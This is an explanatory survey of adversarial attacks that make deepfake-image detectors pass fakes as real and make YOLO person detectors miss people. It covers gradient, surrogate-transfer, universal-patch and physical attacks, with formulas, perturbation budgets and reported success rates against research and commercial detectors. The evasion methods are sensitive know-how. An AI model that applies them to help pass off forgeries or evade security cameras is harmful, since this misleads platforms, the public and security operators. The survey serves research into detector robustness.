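# Adversarial attacks on deepfake detectors and person detectors

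## What are forensic classifiers and person detectors, and what counts as an attack?

A forensic classifier is a model that scores how likely it is that a piece of media was manipulated or machine-generated. It is mainly used against deepfakes, which are images, video and audio that a neural network has fabricated or altered. A person detector is a model that draws a box around each person in an image and gives each box a confidence score. Security cameras and drones use these models to detect people.

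Forensic classifiers and person detectors are both neural networks that learned their different tasks from examples, and both fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong. A forger who wants a fabricated portrait to pass as a photograph needs to get one score below a threshold, while an intruder who wants to walk past a camera unnoticed has to lower many scores with far less control over the picture.

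### A platform that screens profile photos

A 17-year-old high-school student invented Andrew Walz, a candidate for Congress in Rhode Island, and Twitter marked the candidate's account as verified. The student took the portrait from This Person Does Not Exist, a website that generates a new face every time the page loads. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) ran the portrait through a forensic classifier, which rated it 87% likely to be fake. They then changed the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice, and the same classifier rated it 99% likely to be real.

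LinkedIn's classifier for profile pictures, described in *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues, 2023), is typical of forensic classifiers. The software resizes the photo to 512 by 512 pixels. A network already trained for general image recognition turns those pixels into a long list of numbers, and a few final layers reduce the list to a single score between 0 and 1, where 1 means almost certainly generated. The team trained only these final layers, on 30,000 real faces and 30,000 generated ones.

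A score is not yet a verdict. For that the operator has to choose a threshold, written τ: if the score f(x) of an image x reaches τ, the system flags the image as fake, and otherwise lets it through. The LinkedIn team set τ so that 0.5% of real photos would land on the wrong side. At that setting the classifier caught 98% of faces from generators it had seen in training and 84.5% of faces from generators it had not. For one of the unseen generators, Midjourney, the figure was 19.4%. Nobody was attacking anything in this test. A forger in 2023 could have beaten the classifier four times out of five just by picking the right generator, and any claim about an attack has to start from that baseline. (LinkedIn has since replaced the model, and states that it does not use the one described to take action against members.)

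It is harder to tell which cues determine the score. Carlini and Farid divide forensic cues into low-level and high-level ones. Low-level cues are traces in the pixels, such as odd noise statistics or the regular patterns in spatial frequencies that a generator leaves when it enlarges a small image. They are useful because they are often invisible to people, but resizing or recompressing the file can erase them, and a new generator may not leave them at all. High-level cues concern what the picture shows. A face in a video may blink too rarely, the head may point in a slightly different direction from its features, or a faked politician may lack the real one's mannerisms. These cues survive compression better, but they tend to disappear as generators improve.

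It isn't obvious which sort of cue a trained network has learned. Aniano Porcile and colleagues argue that theirs learned something about the structure of faces. Their best evidence is that turning the photos upside down cut the catch rate from 98% to 77.7%, which should not happen to a detector that relies on pixel noise. They also found that the classifier missed every generated picture without a face. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the real training photos had no face, while all the fake ones did, so the network may simply have learned to label pictures without faces as real.

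### A camera that raises an alarm

*SafeGuard ASF* (2026) describes a humanoid robot for industrial safety that, among other duties, looks for intruders. Its alarm rule has three conditions: the person is in a restricted zone, the time is outside permitted hours, and the system does not recognise the person as authorised. The rule depends on a person detector and cannot be applied to anyone the detector fails to draw a box around.

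The detector in that robot belongs to the YOLO family, which began with *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015). Older systems ran a classifier over thousands of patches of an image, whereas YOLO processes the whole image in one pass. It divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes for each cell, 98 in all. For each box, it predicts the centre, width, height and a confidence score, defined as the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by how well the box should fit it. For each cell, it also predicts the probability of every class of object (person, dog, car), assuming the cell contains an object. Multiplying the probability of "person" by a box's confidence score gives a score for how likely the box is to contain a person and how well it fits. The software drops boxes that score below a threshold. Where several of the remaining boxes cover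 the same object, it keeps only the highest-scoring one, a step called non-maximum suppression.

The most important version for the early attacks is YOLOv2, which Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé attacked in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. It uses a finer grid with five boxes per cell, and each box has class scores and an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. In a current design, described by Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, one branch of the network outputs 8,400 candidate boxes, each with four numbers for the box and one score per class, but no separate objectness score. The default branch returns at most 300 detections and needs no clean-up. An attack on YOLO26 therefore has to lower the "person" score rather than objectness. Against either model, the attack must suppress every candidate box that fits the person well,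 because the detector will still report the person if one such box remains.

Testers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. They measure the match by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, give the usual rule that a box is a hit if this ratio exceeds 0.5. The rule is fairly forgiving, since a box of exactly the right size can be almost a third of its width too far to the left and still count.

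### Counting the errors

For a forensic classifier, the true positive rate is the share of fakes that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of real items that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. An operator can't judge how far to trust a flag from these rates alone, because that also depends on how common fakes are.

Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 is fake, and that a classifier catches 90% of fakes while flagging 5% of real images. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are fake and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 real ones, which is 4,995. So fewer than 2% of the 5,085 flagged images are fake. The stricter LinkedIn setting, which catches 98% of fakes and flags 0.5% of real photos, would raise that share to only about 16%.

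One in 1,000 is, if anything, too high. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) collected almost 15 million Twitter profile photos in March 2023 and identified 7,723 as generated, or 0.052%, about one in 1,900. They looked only for the type of face that This Person Does Not Exist produces, so the full share was probably higher. A false positive rate of 5% on that collection would have meant some 750,000 wrongly flagged users. The team instead discarded photos without a sufficiently large face, which removed 57% of them, and set the threshold at 0.99. They estimate that 1.4% of their flags were wrong, or about 7 real photos in every million. That estimate may be somewhat too low, because it comes from photos they labelled by hand, and they left out 90 of 1,000 as too hard to classify.

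Researchers often measure classifiers with the AUC, which does not depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An attack can push the AUC below 0.5, towards 0, which means the altered fakes tend to score as more genuine than real photos. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it averages over all thresholds, including those that flag too many real items for any platform to use, so a classifier with an AUC of 0.97 may still be useless at a threshold that allows only 7 false flags per million.

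Person detectors need different measures because an image has no fixed number of "non-persons" from which to calculate a false positive rate. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of real people that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve. Thys and colleagues fix the threshold at 0.4, a sensible setting for clean images, and interpret recall under attack as the share of alarms that the system still raises.

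Operators also count false detections per frame, and this rate changes when the camera moves to a new location. In the drone tests of *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), a threshold tuned to give one false detection per frame gave up to 3.08 at new locations. An operator who responds by raising the threshold makes an attack easier, because each box's confidence score then needs a smaller drop to fall below it.

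Attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of attacked inputs that fool the model, but the denominator varies. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, count only fakes that the classifier caught before the attack. Suppose a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 fakes. If an attack gets 300 of those 900 past the classifier, and the 100 it originally missed still pass, the ASR by their definition is 33%. Counting all 1,000 fakes would give 40%, because the successes would include the 100 that passed without the attack.

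### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Most attacks in this field are meant to make a detector miss a fake or a person. This is called evasion, where the attacker manipulates the input to a finished model, as opposed to poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data. Other attacks are meant to cause false alarms. Carlini and Farid could make real photos register as fake, which would help anyone hoping to discredit a genuine picture, though it took larger changes. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) describes attacks that flood camera operators with ghost detections.

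Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and may or may not be able to submit inputs and see the results. Such an attacker can still prepare the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box more strictly as full knowledge, including the training data, and calls anything between white-box and black-box gray-box. White-box tests measure the worst case, which can occur in practice because anyone with a copy of a published or stolen model has its parameters.

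An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in place. If a platform blurs every upload before scoring it, an adaptive attacker includes the blur in the calculation to find changes that still fool the detector after blurring. Tests that involve only attackers unaware of a defence are weak evidence that it works.

Then there is the question of what the attacker may change. For digital images, researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. With δ for the change and ε for the budget, the attacker looks for

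$$\delta \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) < \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

Mamede and colleagues use a budget of 8/255. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change each one by at most 8, about 3% of the range. This limit is only a rough proxy for what people will not notice.

The budget makes sense for a forger, who controls every pixel of the file and can check the result before uploading it. The platform may resize and compress the file afterwards, but little else changes it before it reaches the classifier. A person in front of a camera can't edit the file. They can choose what to wear or carry, but the image also depends on distance, angle, light, the folds in a shirt and the camera's own processing. Variation in these would hide a 3% change in brightness, so physical attacks mostly use bold, visible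 patterns such as a printed patch.

The standard way to prepare for conditions that the attacker cannot control is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The idea is to optimise the attack for its average effect over many random changes of view, instead of for one exact image:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big].$$

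Here x is the original and x′ the altered version. T is a range of transformations, such as rotation, scaling and lighting changes, and t is one drawn at random, so the model receives t(x′). P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to y, the answer the attacker wants. The second term penalises visible differences, measured by d, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. At each step the computer draws a few transformations, calculates how changing x′ would affect the average across them, and adjusts x′ accordingly. Against a person detector, the attacker replaces the first term with one that rewards low person scores.

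Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier would take it for a rifle. Out of 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as something else wrong, and 2 as a turtle. The attack success rate is 82% if only "rifle" counts as success, or 98% if any wrong label does. An attack that must survive a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger change. Forgers face a milder form of this trade-off. Mamede and colleagues apply the same method to deepfakes, using slight rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise rather than a full range of poses.

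## Why can tiny pixel changes make a fake image pass as real?

Engineers train a neural network by measuring its error, calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect that error, and adjusting the parameters to reduce it. Someone who has a copy of a trained forensic classifier can run almost the same calculation on an image, keeping the parameters fixed and changing the pixels instead.

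### Following the gradient downhill

Standard software can calculate the gradient of the "fake" score f(x), written ∇f(x), which has one number for every colour value in the image. If the number is positive, raising that colour value slightly would raise the score, so the attacker lowers the colour value instead. If the number is negative, the attacker raises it.

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every colour value by the whole budget ε in the direction that lowers the score:

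$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla f(x)\big).$$

As De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, point out, this single step is the best possible one only when ε is vanishingly small. The gradient gives the slope at the original image, and the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

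$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla f(x^{t}))\big).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. If a step moves a colour value more than ε from its original value, the projection moves it back to the edge of the permitted range.

Even a one-step attack can sharply reduce a detector's accuracy. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) reports such an attack on a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, trained to recognise pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion. At a strength of 0.01, the attack cut accuracy from 99.8% to 44.7%. The published precision and recall imply that the network caught only about 7% of the fakes but still labelled 83% of the attacked real photos correctly. At 0.05, it caught about as few fakes but labelled 95% of the real photos correctly. The longer step in the same direction made the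 attack on real photos less effective, a weakness that PGD addresses.

### Two ways to state the attacker's problem

Carlini and Farid used both of the standard formulations. One looks for the smallest change that succeeds:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) < \tau .$$

The expression ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and p sets how. With p = 0 it counts the altered values, with p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares, and with p = ∞ it is the largest single alteration. Gradient descent copes badly with a hard condition such as f(x+δ) < τ, so in practice the attacker turns the condition into a penalty:

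$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 + c\, f(x+\delta).$$

If c is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than it needs to, and if c is too small, the change is tiny and the image still counts as fake. To find roughly the smallest c that works, the computer repeatedly tries the middle value of the range and discards the half that can't contain the answer.

The other formulation fixes the budget and asks for the greatest effect within it:

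$$\min_{\delta}\ f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

PGD solves the fixed-budget version of the problem, which doesn't require a search for c. This version suits comparisons between detectors because each one is tested with the same budget. The smallest-change version shows more about fragility because it measures how close each image is to being misclassified.

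### Why so many small changes add up

A toy classifier makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the score is just a weighted sum of the colour values, which run from 0 to 1:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i, \qquad n = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528, \qquad w_i = \pm 0.001 .$$

No single value matters much. Taking one from black to full brightness moves the score by 0.001. But suppose an attacker shifts every value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, and always picks the direction that lowers the score. The effects all add up:

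$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.59 .$$

That would take a score of 0.87 down to 0.28. If the attacker instead chose each direction by tossing a coin, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.0015 ,$$

or 388 times less. With equal weights this ratio is simply the square root of n, so it grows with the image. At 512 by 512 pixels it would be 887.

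For small changes to its input, a real network behaves roughly like a linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights. A classifier can therefore pass ordinary robustness tests and still fail under attack. The main classifier that Carlini and Farid attacked had an AUC of 0.97 on untouched images and stayed above 0.94 after blurring and JPEG compression. When they changed the lowest bit of the pixels in the directions given by the gradient, the AUC fell to 0.0005.

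### The attacks of 2020

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (2018) describes adversarial attacks on networks that detect edits such as resizing or median filtering. Carlini and Farid then applied the method to detectors of fully generated images, and most later work on the subject builds on theirs.

Their main target was a detector that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. Wang's team took a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise everyday objects and trained it further on 720,000 images, half of them photographs from the LSUN collection and half fakes from a single generator, ProGAN. They blurred and compressed some of the training images at random so that the detector would still work on images processed in these ways. It recognised fakes from many generators that were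 not used in its training, which made it one of the most promising detectors of its day.

Carlini and Farid tested 10,000 fakes with the classifier's threshold set to flag 5% of real photos as fake. In their smallest-change attack, a pixel change δ with a 2-norm of 0.02 was enough to make half the fakes pass as real, and at 0.1 the classifier caught only 0.1% of them. Spread over 150,528 colour values, a 2-norm of 0.02 is a typical shift of about 1/76 of one brightness level. Image files store only whole levels, so saving the picture as a PNG rounded away the change and made the attack useless.

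They therefore switched to changes of one full level, which alter only the lowest-order bit of a stored value, and looked for the fewest pixels they had to change to fool the classifier. After each round, the program restored the pixels it had changed least, locked them, and attacked again with the rest. With 2% of the pixels changed (about 1,000 of 50,176), 71.3% of the fakes passed as real. With 4% changed, 89.7% passed, and with less than 11% changed, nearly all did. These images still fooled the classifier after being saved as PNG or even JPEG.

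A second classifier, by Frank and colleagues, also identifies which generator made an image. Carlini and Farid counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled a fake image "real", not if it identified the wrong generator. Changing the lowest bit of half the pixels cut the classifier's detection rate on ProGAN images from 99% to 0%.

All these attacks need a fresh calculation for each image, although it takes less than a tenth of a second. The universal patch does away with that. It is a single square of visible noise, 24 by 24 pixels or about 1% of the picture, that a forger can paste onto any fake. To make it, Carlini and Farid minimised the total score over a set X of training images:

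$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{x \in X} f(x_\delta),$$

where x_δ is image x with the patch δ laid over it. They optimised the patch on up to 5,000 images and tested it on the separate 10,000. The AUC dropped from 0.966 to 0.085. The toy classifier shows why so small an area can be enough. The patch covers only 1,728 colour values, but the attacker can push each of them all the way to black or to full brightness. If that moves them by half the range on average, the score shifts by 0.86, more than a one-level change to the entire image achieves. The price is that anyone who looks at the picture will see the patch.

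Carlini and Farid had to change just under 7% of the pixels to get half of the real photos flagged as fake, compared with 1% to get half of the fakes classified as real. They found this surprising and didn't explain it. The Stable Diffusion classifier described above had the same imbalance, so it isn't limited to one network. Perhaps it is easier to disrupt the traces a generator leaves in an image than to fake them, though neither experiment tests that.

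### Did the classifier learn to spot JPEGs?

An ordinary image classifier is much harder to fool than a fake-image detector. Carlini and Farid compared the detector they attacked with a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into everyday categories. They write in one place that fooling the ordinary classifier took a change more than 16 times larger, and in another that it took one roughly 10 times larger. The architecture and image size were the same, so the difference must come from the task or the training data.

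Carlini and Farid suspected that traces of JPEG compression explained why such small changes worked, but they said they had not confirmed this. When they averaged the changes that fooled the forensic classifier over 2,000 fakes, they found a regular pattern lined up with a grid of 8-by-8-pixel squares. JPEG compresses pictures in squares of that size and leaves faint seams between them. If the real training photos had been through JPEG and the fakes had not, the network could have learned to treat the seams as a sign that an image is real. An attacker would then only need to add faint seams to a fake.

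The training data did have the imbalance. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists the real images in that dataset as mostly JPEGs later saved as PNG, and the fakes as PNGs from the start. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) reports that all of LSUN's bedroom photos had been JPEG-compressed at quality 75, with the 8-by-8 grid clearly visible.

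Networks do pick up on this. In *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World*, Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) retrained the same classifier without the random blurring and compression, and it classified 83.3% of a balanced test set correctly. When they lightly compressed only the fakes, accuracy fell to 50.1%, no better than chance.

Compression could also have erased the generator's traces, which would produce the same drop. Grommelt and colleagues avoided this problem by testing real photos, which have no such traces. They trained their detector on GenImage, a popular dataset with the same format imbalance. It labelled 80.5% of the portraits as real when they were uncompressed, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. *AEROBLADE* (2024) reports a similar effect in DIRE, a detector that works on difference maps, which record how an image differs from a diffusion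 model's reconstruction of it. The test used maps from 1,000 generated images and converted half of the maps to JPEG. DIRE classified the JPEG half as real.

The conjecture is plausible, but none of these experiments shows whether it holds for the classifier that Carlini and Farid attacked. Wang and colleagues randomly compressed 10% of the real and fake training images in one version and 50% in another, which makes the seams a less dependable cue. The grid could also have another cause. Corvi and colleagues found that a generator that enlarges a small image by a factor of 8 leaves its own pattern, which repeats every 8 pixels. An attack that cancelled this pattern would also line up with an 8-pixel grid. However, Wang and colleagues saw relatively few repeating patterns in images from ProGAN, the only generator in their training set, which counts against this explanation.

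A direct test would retrain the classifier on real and fake images in matching formats, then check whether the grid disappears and whether the attack needs a larger change. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) did part of this test in *RAID*, a benchmark of attacked images. They retrained the same design on fakes with the same format and compression as the real photos, and a white-box attack still reduced its AUC from 0.99 to 0.00. The attack can therefore work without a format mismatch. But it could change pixel values by up to 16/255, sixteen times the one-level change used in 2020, so the result doesn't show whether retraining made the classifier less fragile.

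*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) traces the mismatch to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that the forged and genuine pictures in one dataset had different JPEG quality settings. The mismatch still distorts results. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector appeared to improve when the GenImage pictures were heavily compressed, but half of that improvement disappeared when every picture was first saved at the same quality.

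### A signal that is faint to begin with

JPEG seams are one example of a broader weakness. De Rosa and colleagues write that forensic detectors rely on "subtle and easily perturbed traces". Images of a dog and a lorry differ by large amounts in thousands of pixels, so a classifier can separate them by a wide margin, but a generated portrait may differ from a photograph only in its finest texture.

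The bias-free method mentioned above trains on real photos paired with a generator's reconstructions of them, so the real and fake versions show the same scene. A classifier that labels both correctly has to switch its answer somewhere between two nearly identical images. At least one of them is therefore within half their distance of the decision boundary, and a change of that size is enough to flip its label. Better training can't remove this limit, because it comes from how similar the images are.

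There is good evidence that detectors rely on low-level cues. Wang and colleagues ranked fakes by detector score and found that, for most generators, the ones rated most fake looked no worse than the others. Corvi and colleagues found clear differences between real and generated images in the middle and high spatial frequencies, which hold fine detail. De Rosa and colleagues found that most of the noise that fools convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, was also in the medium-high frequencies.

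*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reports that ordinary image classifiers that resist attack rely on low frequencies, meaning broad shapes and shading, while standard ones make more use of the middle range. A network can recognise dogs without fine texture, but a forensic classifier that ignored it would lose much of its evidence.

Detectors can use more than fine detail, though. Wang and colleagues' classifier still separated ProGAN fakes from real photos perfectly after blurring and compression, and they concluded that the traces probably exist across several frequency bands. That fits the toy example, where the evidence is weak at every pixel but strong in total. Untargeted damage barely affects such a signal, but a coordinated change of one brightness level destroys it.

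Detectors built on CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions, depend mainly on lower frequencies, so they should be harder to attack if fine detail is the only weakness. De Rosa and colleagues attacked four of these detectors and four convolutional ones, and PGD succeeded on every image against all eight. Because the attack budgets were so large, the test can't show which design would fail first under smaller ones. It does show that relying on lower frequencies doesn't protect a detector from an attacker with full access. The faintness of the signal can explain why forensic classifiers fail under such small changes, but neural networks of all kinds fail under gradient attacks when the changes are large enough.

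### White-box attacks in 2025 and 2026

After five years of new designs, detectors without a special defence such as adversarial training still fail under attack. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven of them at 16/255, and the AUC fell to 0.00 for five and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. The AUC would fall less for a forger, who would alter only the fakes. The team also altered the real photos, which helps make the detectors rate real photos as more likely to be fake than the fakes themselves. The team does not describe changes of this size as imperceptible.

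Detectors with no trained classifier at all seemed a possible way out. Many image generators include an autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one compresses an image into a short code and the other rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder tends to rebuild its own generator's pictures more accurately than photographs. A detector such as *AEROBLADE* measures the rebuilding error and flags images for which it is low. There is no "fake" score from a trained network to differentiate. But the autoencoder is itself a neural network, so an attacker can follow its gradient uphill and make a fake harder to rebuild:

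$$\max_{\delta}\ d\big(x+\delta,\ D(E(x+\delta))\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

E is the network that compresses the image, D is the network that rebuilds it, and d measures how different two images look. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) tried this on three such detectors in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, altering only the fakes. At 3/255 or 4/255, the AUC was generally at or below 0.5. The sample was small, with 300 fakes and 100 real photos. Still, the attacker is in an unusually strong position, because a forger who makes a picture with an openly published generator already has the autoencoder that is best at recognising it. Keeping the detector secret therefore doesn't help much.

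Adding a trained classifier on top of the reconstruction doesn't make the detector robust to attack. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports white-box attacks that brought the accuracy of three detectors close to zero in tests with four generators.

Demchenko and colleagues found one measurement that improved under attack. The newest of their three detectors, RDD, can also score how well the diffusion model, rather than just the autoencoder, reproduces an image's compressed code. On unaltered Midjourney pictures, this score was little better than guessing. It became more reliable as the attack grew stronger, because the added noise pushed the fakes away from anything the model could reproduce. The score helped a good deal against a variant of the attack that targets the compressed code, but much less against the attack in the formula above. Neither attack was designed to fool this score,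 so its value against an attacker who adapts to it is unknown.

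## Can an attacker fool a forensic classifier without seeing inside it?

If a platform keeps its forensic classifier private, attackers can't use the classifier's parameters to compute the gradients that a white-box attack needs. Carlini and Farid tested how much protection this gives. They trained their own surrogate classifier, attacked it with full access, and then ran the altered images through the classifier by Wang and colleagues without using its parameters.

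The surrogate was a worse detector than the target. It was a ResNet-18, smaller than the target's ResNet-50, and had not been pretrained on images of everyday objects. Its AUC on unaltered images was 0.85, against 0.96 for the target. Changes of one brightness level lowered the surrogate's AUC to 0.003, and the same altered images lowered the target's to 0.22, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

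Carlini and Farid call this the weakest of their attacks and also the most realistic. But their attacker started with some useful knowledge. The surrogate and the target were both ResNets trained on ProGAN fakes and the kind of real photos that ProGAN imitates. Much of the later research is about attacks whose surrogate has less in common with the target.

Another black-box method is the query attack. An attacker who can submit images to the target and see the results can use them to work out which changes help. This method needs no surrogate, although an attacker can combine it with one.

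### Why a mistake carries over

The toy classifier with 150,528 colour values and weights of ±0.001 shows how an attack on one model can damage another. Suppose that the surrogate has weights of the same size, and that their signs match the target's for a share q of the colour values. The attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score. The target's score then falls by

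$$(2q-1) \times 150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \varepsilon .$$

When the surrogate matches the target on every sign (q = 1), the attack is equivalent to a white-box attack and lowers the score by 0.59 at a budget of 1/255. At q = 0.5, the signs match only as often as chance, and the effects cancel. At q = 0.55, the target's score falls by only 0.06 at 1/255 but by 0.47 at 8/255, so a slight resemblance is enough if the budget is large. Using several surrogates also helps. If seven surrogates independently match the target on 55% of the signs each, their majority sign matches on about 61%, and the effect on the target more than doubles.

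Real networks are not linear, so their similar responses need another explanation. Carlini and Farid say that classifiers trained for the same task respond alike because they draw similar boundaries between real and fake. Mamede and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that networks of the same design may be sensitive to the same small changes, and that networks with the same training data may have learned the same fragile cues. They did not measure gradients, so this remains an interpretation of their results.

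### One surrogate or several

Eddoubi and colleagues built the RAID benchmark from 4,800 real photos and had each of four text-to-image models produce a counterpart of every photo, for 24,000 images in total. They attacked every image with three procedures, each at three budgets (8/255, 16/255 and 32/255), which gave 216,000 attacked images.

Seven detectors served as surrogates. Three are built on CLIP, two are ResNet-50 classifiers that process the whole image, one is a ResNet variant that classifies small patches, and one uses ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. The team retrained four of them because the published versions did poorly on this dataset even without an attack.

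An attack prepared on a single surrogate worked mostly on detectors from the surrogate's own family. At 16/255, noise made for one of the two whole-image ResNets cut the other's AUC from 0.99 to 0.01. Noise made for a CLIP-based detector cut the AUC of the other CLIP-based detectors to between 0.03 and 0.20, but left both ResNets at 0.93 or above. De Rosa and colleagues had found the same gap between CLIP-based and convolutional detectors in 2024. Noise from each of the seven surrogates left at least one target almost unaffected, so an attacker with one surrogate has to guess the target's family correctly.

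Attacking several surrogates together removes much of that guesswork. The attacker looks for one change δ that raises the average error of M detectors:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

Here f_m is the m-th detector, y is the true label, and L is large when the detector gets that label wrong. In the main test, Eddoubi and colleagues prepared the attack on six detectors and tried it on the seventh, repeating this with each detector left out in turn. At 16/255 the AUC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, depending on the detector. The patch-based detector resisted the attack best. Results were similar on images from eleven other generators.

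Any strong noise might confuse a detector, so the team also added random noise within the same limits. They measured damage as the relative fall in AUC:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Random noise caused an average fall of 10% to 16%, depending on the budget, while the attack caused a fall of 65% to 87%, so most of the damage comes from the direction of the changes. The changes are visible, however. The attacked pictures had an average SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images, of 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255.

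Ordinary processing weakens the attack but does not cancel it. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the fall in AUC at 16/255 shrank from 87–98% to 45–67% for the CLIP-based detectors, but stayed at 56–83% for the convolutional ones. The compression itself caused some of the remaining fall, because the team compared everything with uncompressed clean images. They had not tried to design an attack that survives compression.

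### Detectors from outside the group

The leave-one-out test overstates how well the attack works on unseen detectors, because most of the detectors left out had a close relative among the six surrogates, and four of the seven were trained on the same dataset. The team therefore also tested the finished RAID images on nine detectors that had not been used to make them.

The results were mostly milder. Four of the nine detectors were simple ones that the team built by adding a final layer to an existing image network. At 16/255, their AUC fell from between 0.82 and 0.89 to between 0.65 and 0.75. Other groups had trained the remaining five. Three of these also declined moderately, with AIDE falling from 0.78 to 0.60, Effort from 0.70 to 0.56, and DDD from 0.89 to 0.67. The other two fell much further, OmniAID from 0.78 to 0.15 and DDA from 0.93 to 0.34, and it isn't clear why. Seven of the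 nine still ranked fakes above real photos more often than not. Eddoubi and colleagues recommend using RAID only to identify detectors that are not robust, because a detector that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it.

The team also tested two commercial services, Sightengine and HIVE. One example was the fake photo of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread in 2023 and affected the stock market. Sightengine first rated it fake with 70% confidence, but rated it real with 91% confidence after the team added noise prepared on a single open detector.

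A slightly larger trial used 50 real photos and 50 fakes, each fake in a clean and an attacked version. Both services labelled all the real photos correctly but missed more than a third of the clean fakes. Sightengine caught 66% of the clean fakes and none of the attacked ones, a drop too large to put down to chance. HIVE's detection rate fell from 60% to 44%, but that is a difference of eight pictures and so weak evidence. The team calls these results preliminary and reports no random-noise control.

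### Sixty detectors, and a much lower average

To find out which similarities between surrogate and target matter, Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors by combining six network designs, two kinds of earlier training (on everyday objects or on face recognition) and five sets of deepfakes. Three of the designs are convolutional, and three are transformers, which compare distant parts of an image with one another. Each detector served as the surrogate for all the others, which gives 3,540 pairs.

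The team altered 2,000 fakes, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, using two attacks. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks, while CW-EOT uses expectation over transformation and keeps altering the image until its score passes the threshold by a set margin. Both fooled the surrogates more than 99% of the time. Against other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on an average of 7.21% of the fakes the target had previously caught, and CW-EOT on 19.52%.

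Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker's own model resembled the target, but the kind of resemblance that mattered most depended on the attack. With other factors held equal, AutoAttack's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when the two models shared a network design, 9 when they shared earlier training, and 3 when they shared deepfake data. For CW-EOT, the increases were 13, 21, and 19 points. Shared earlier training is the most useful to an attacker, because developers often start from the same few public models. Further training on deepfakes does not seem to remove the weaknesses already present in those models.

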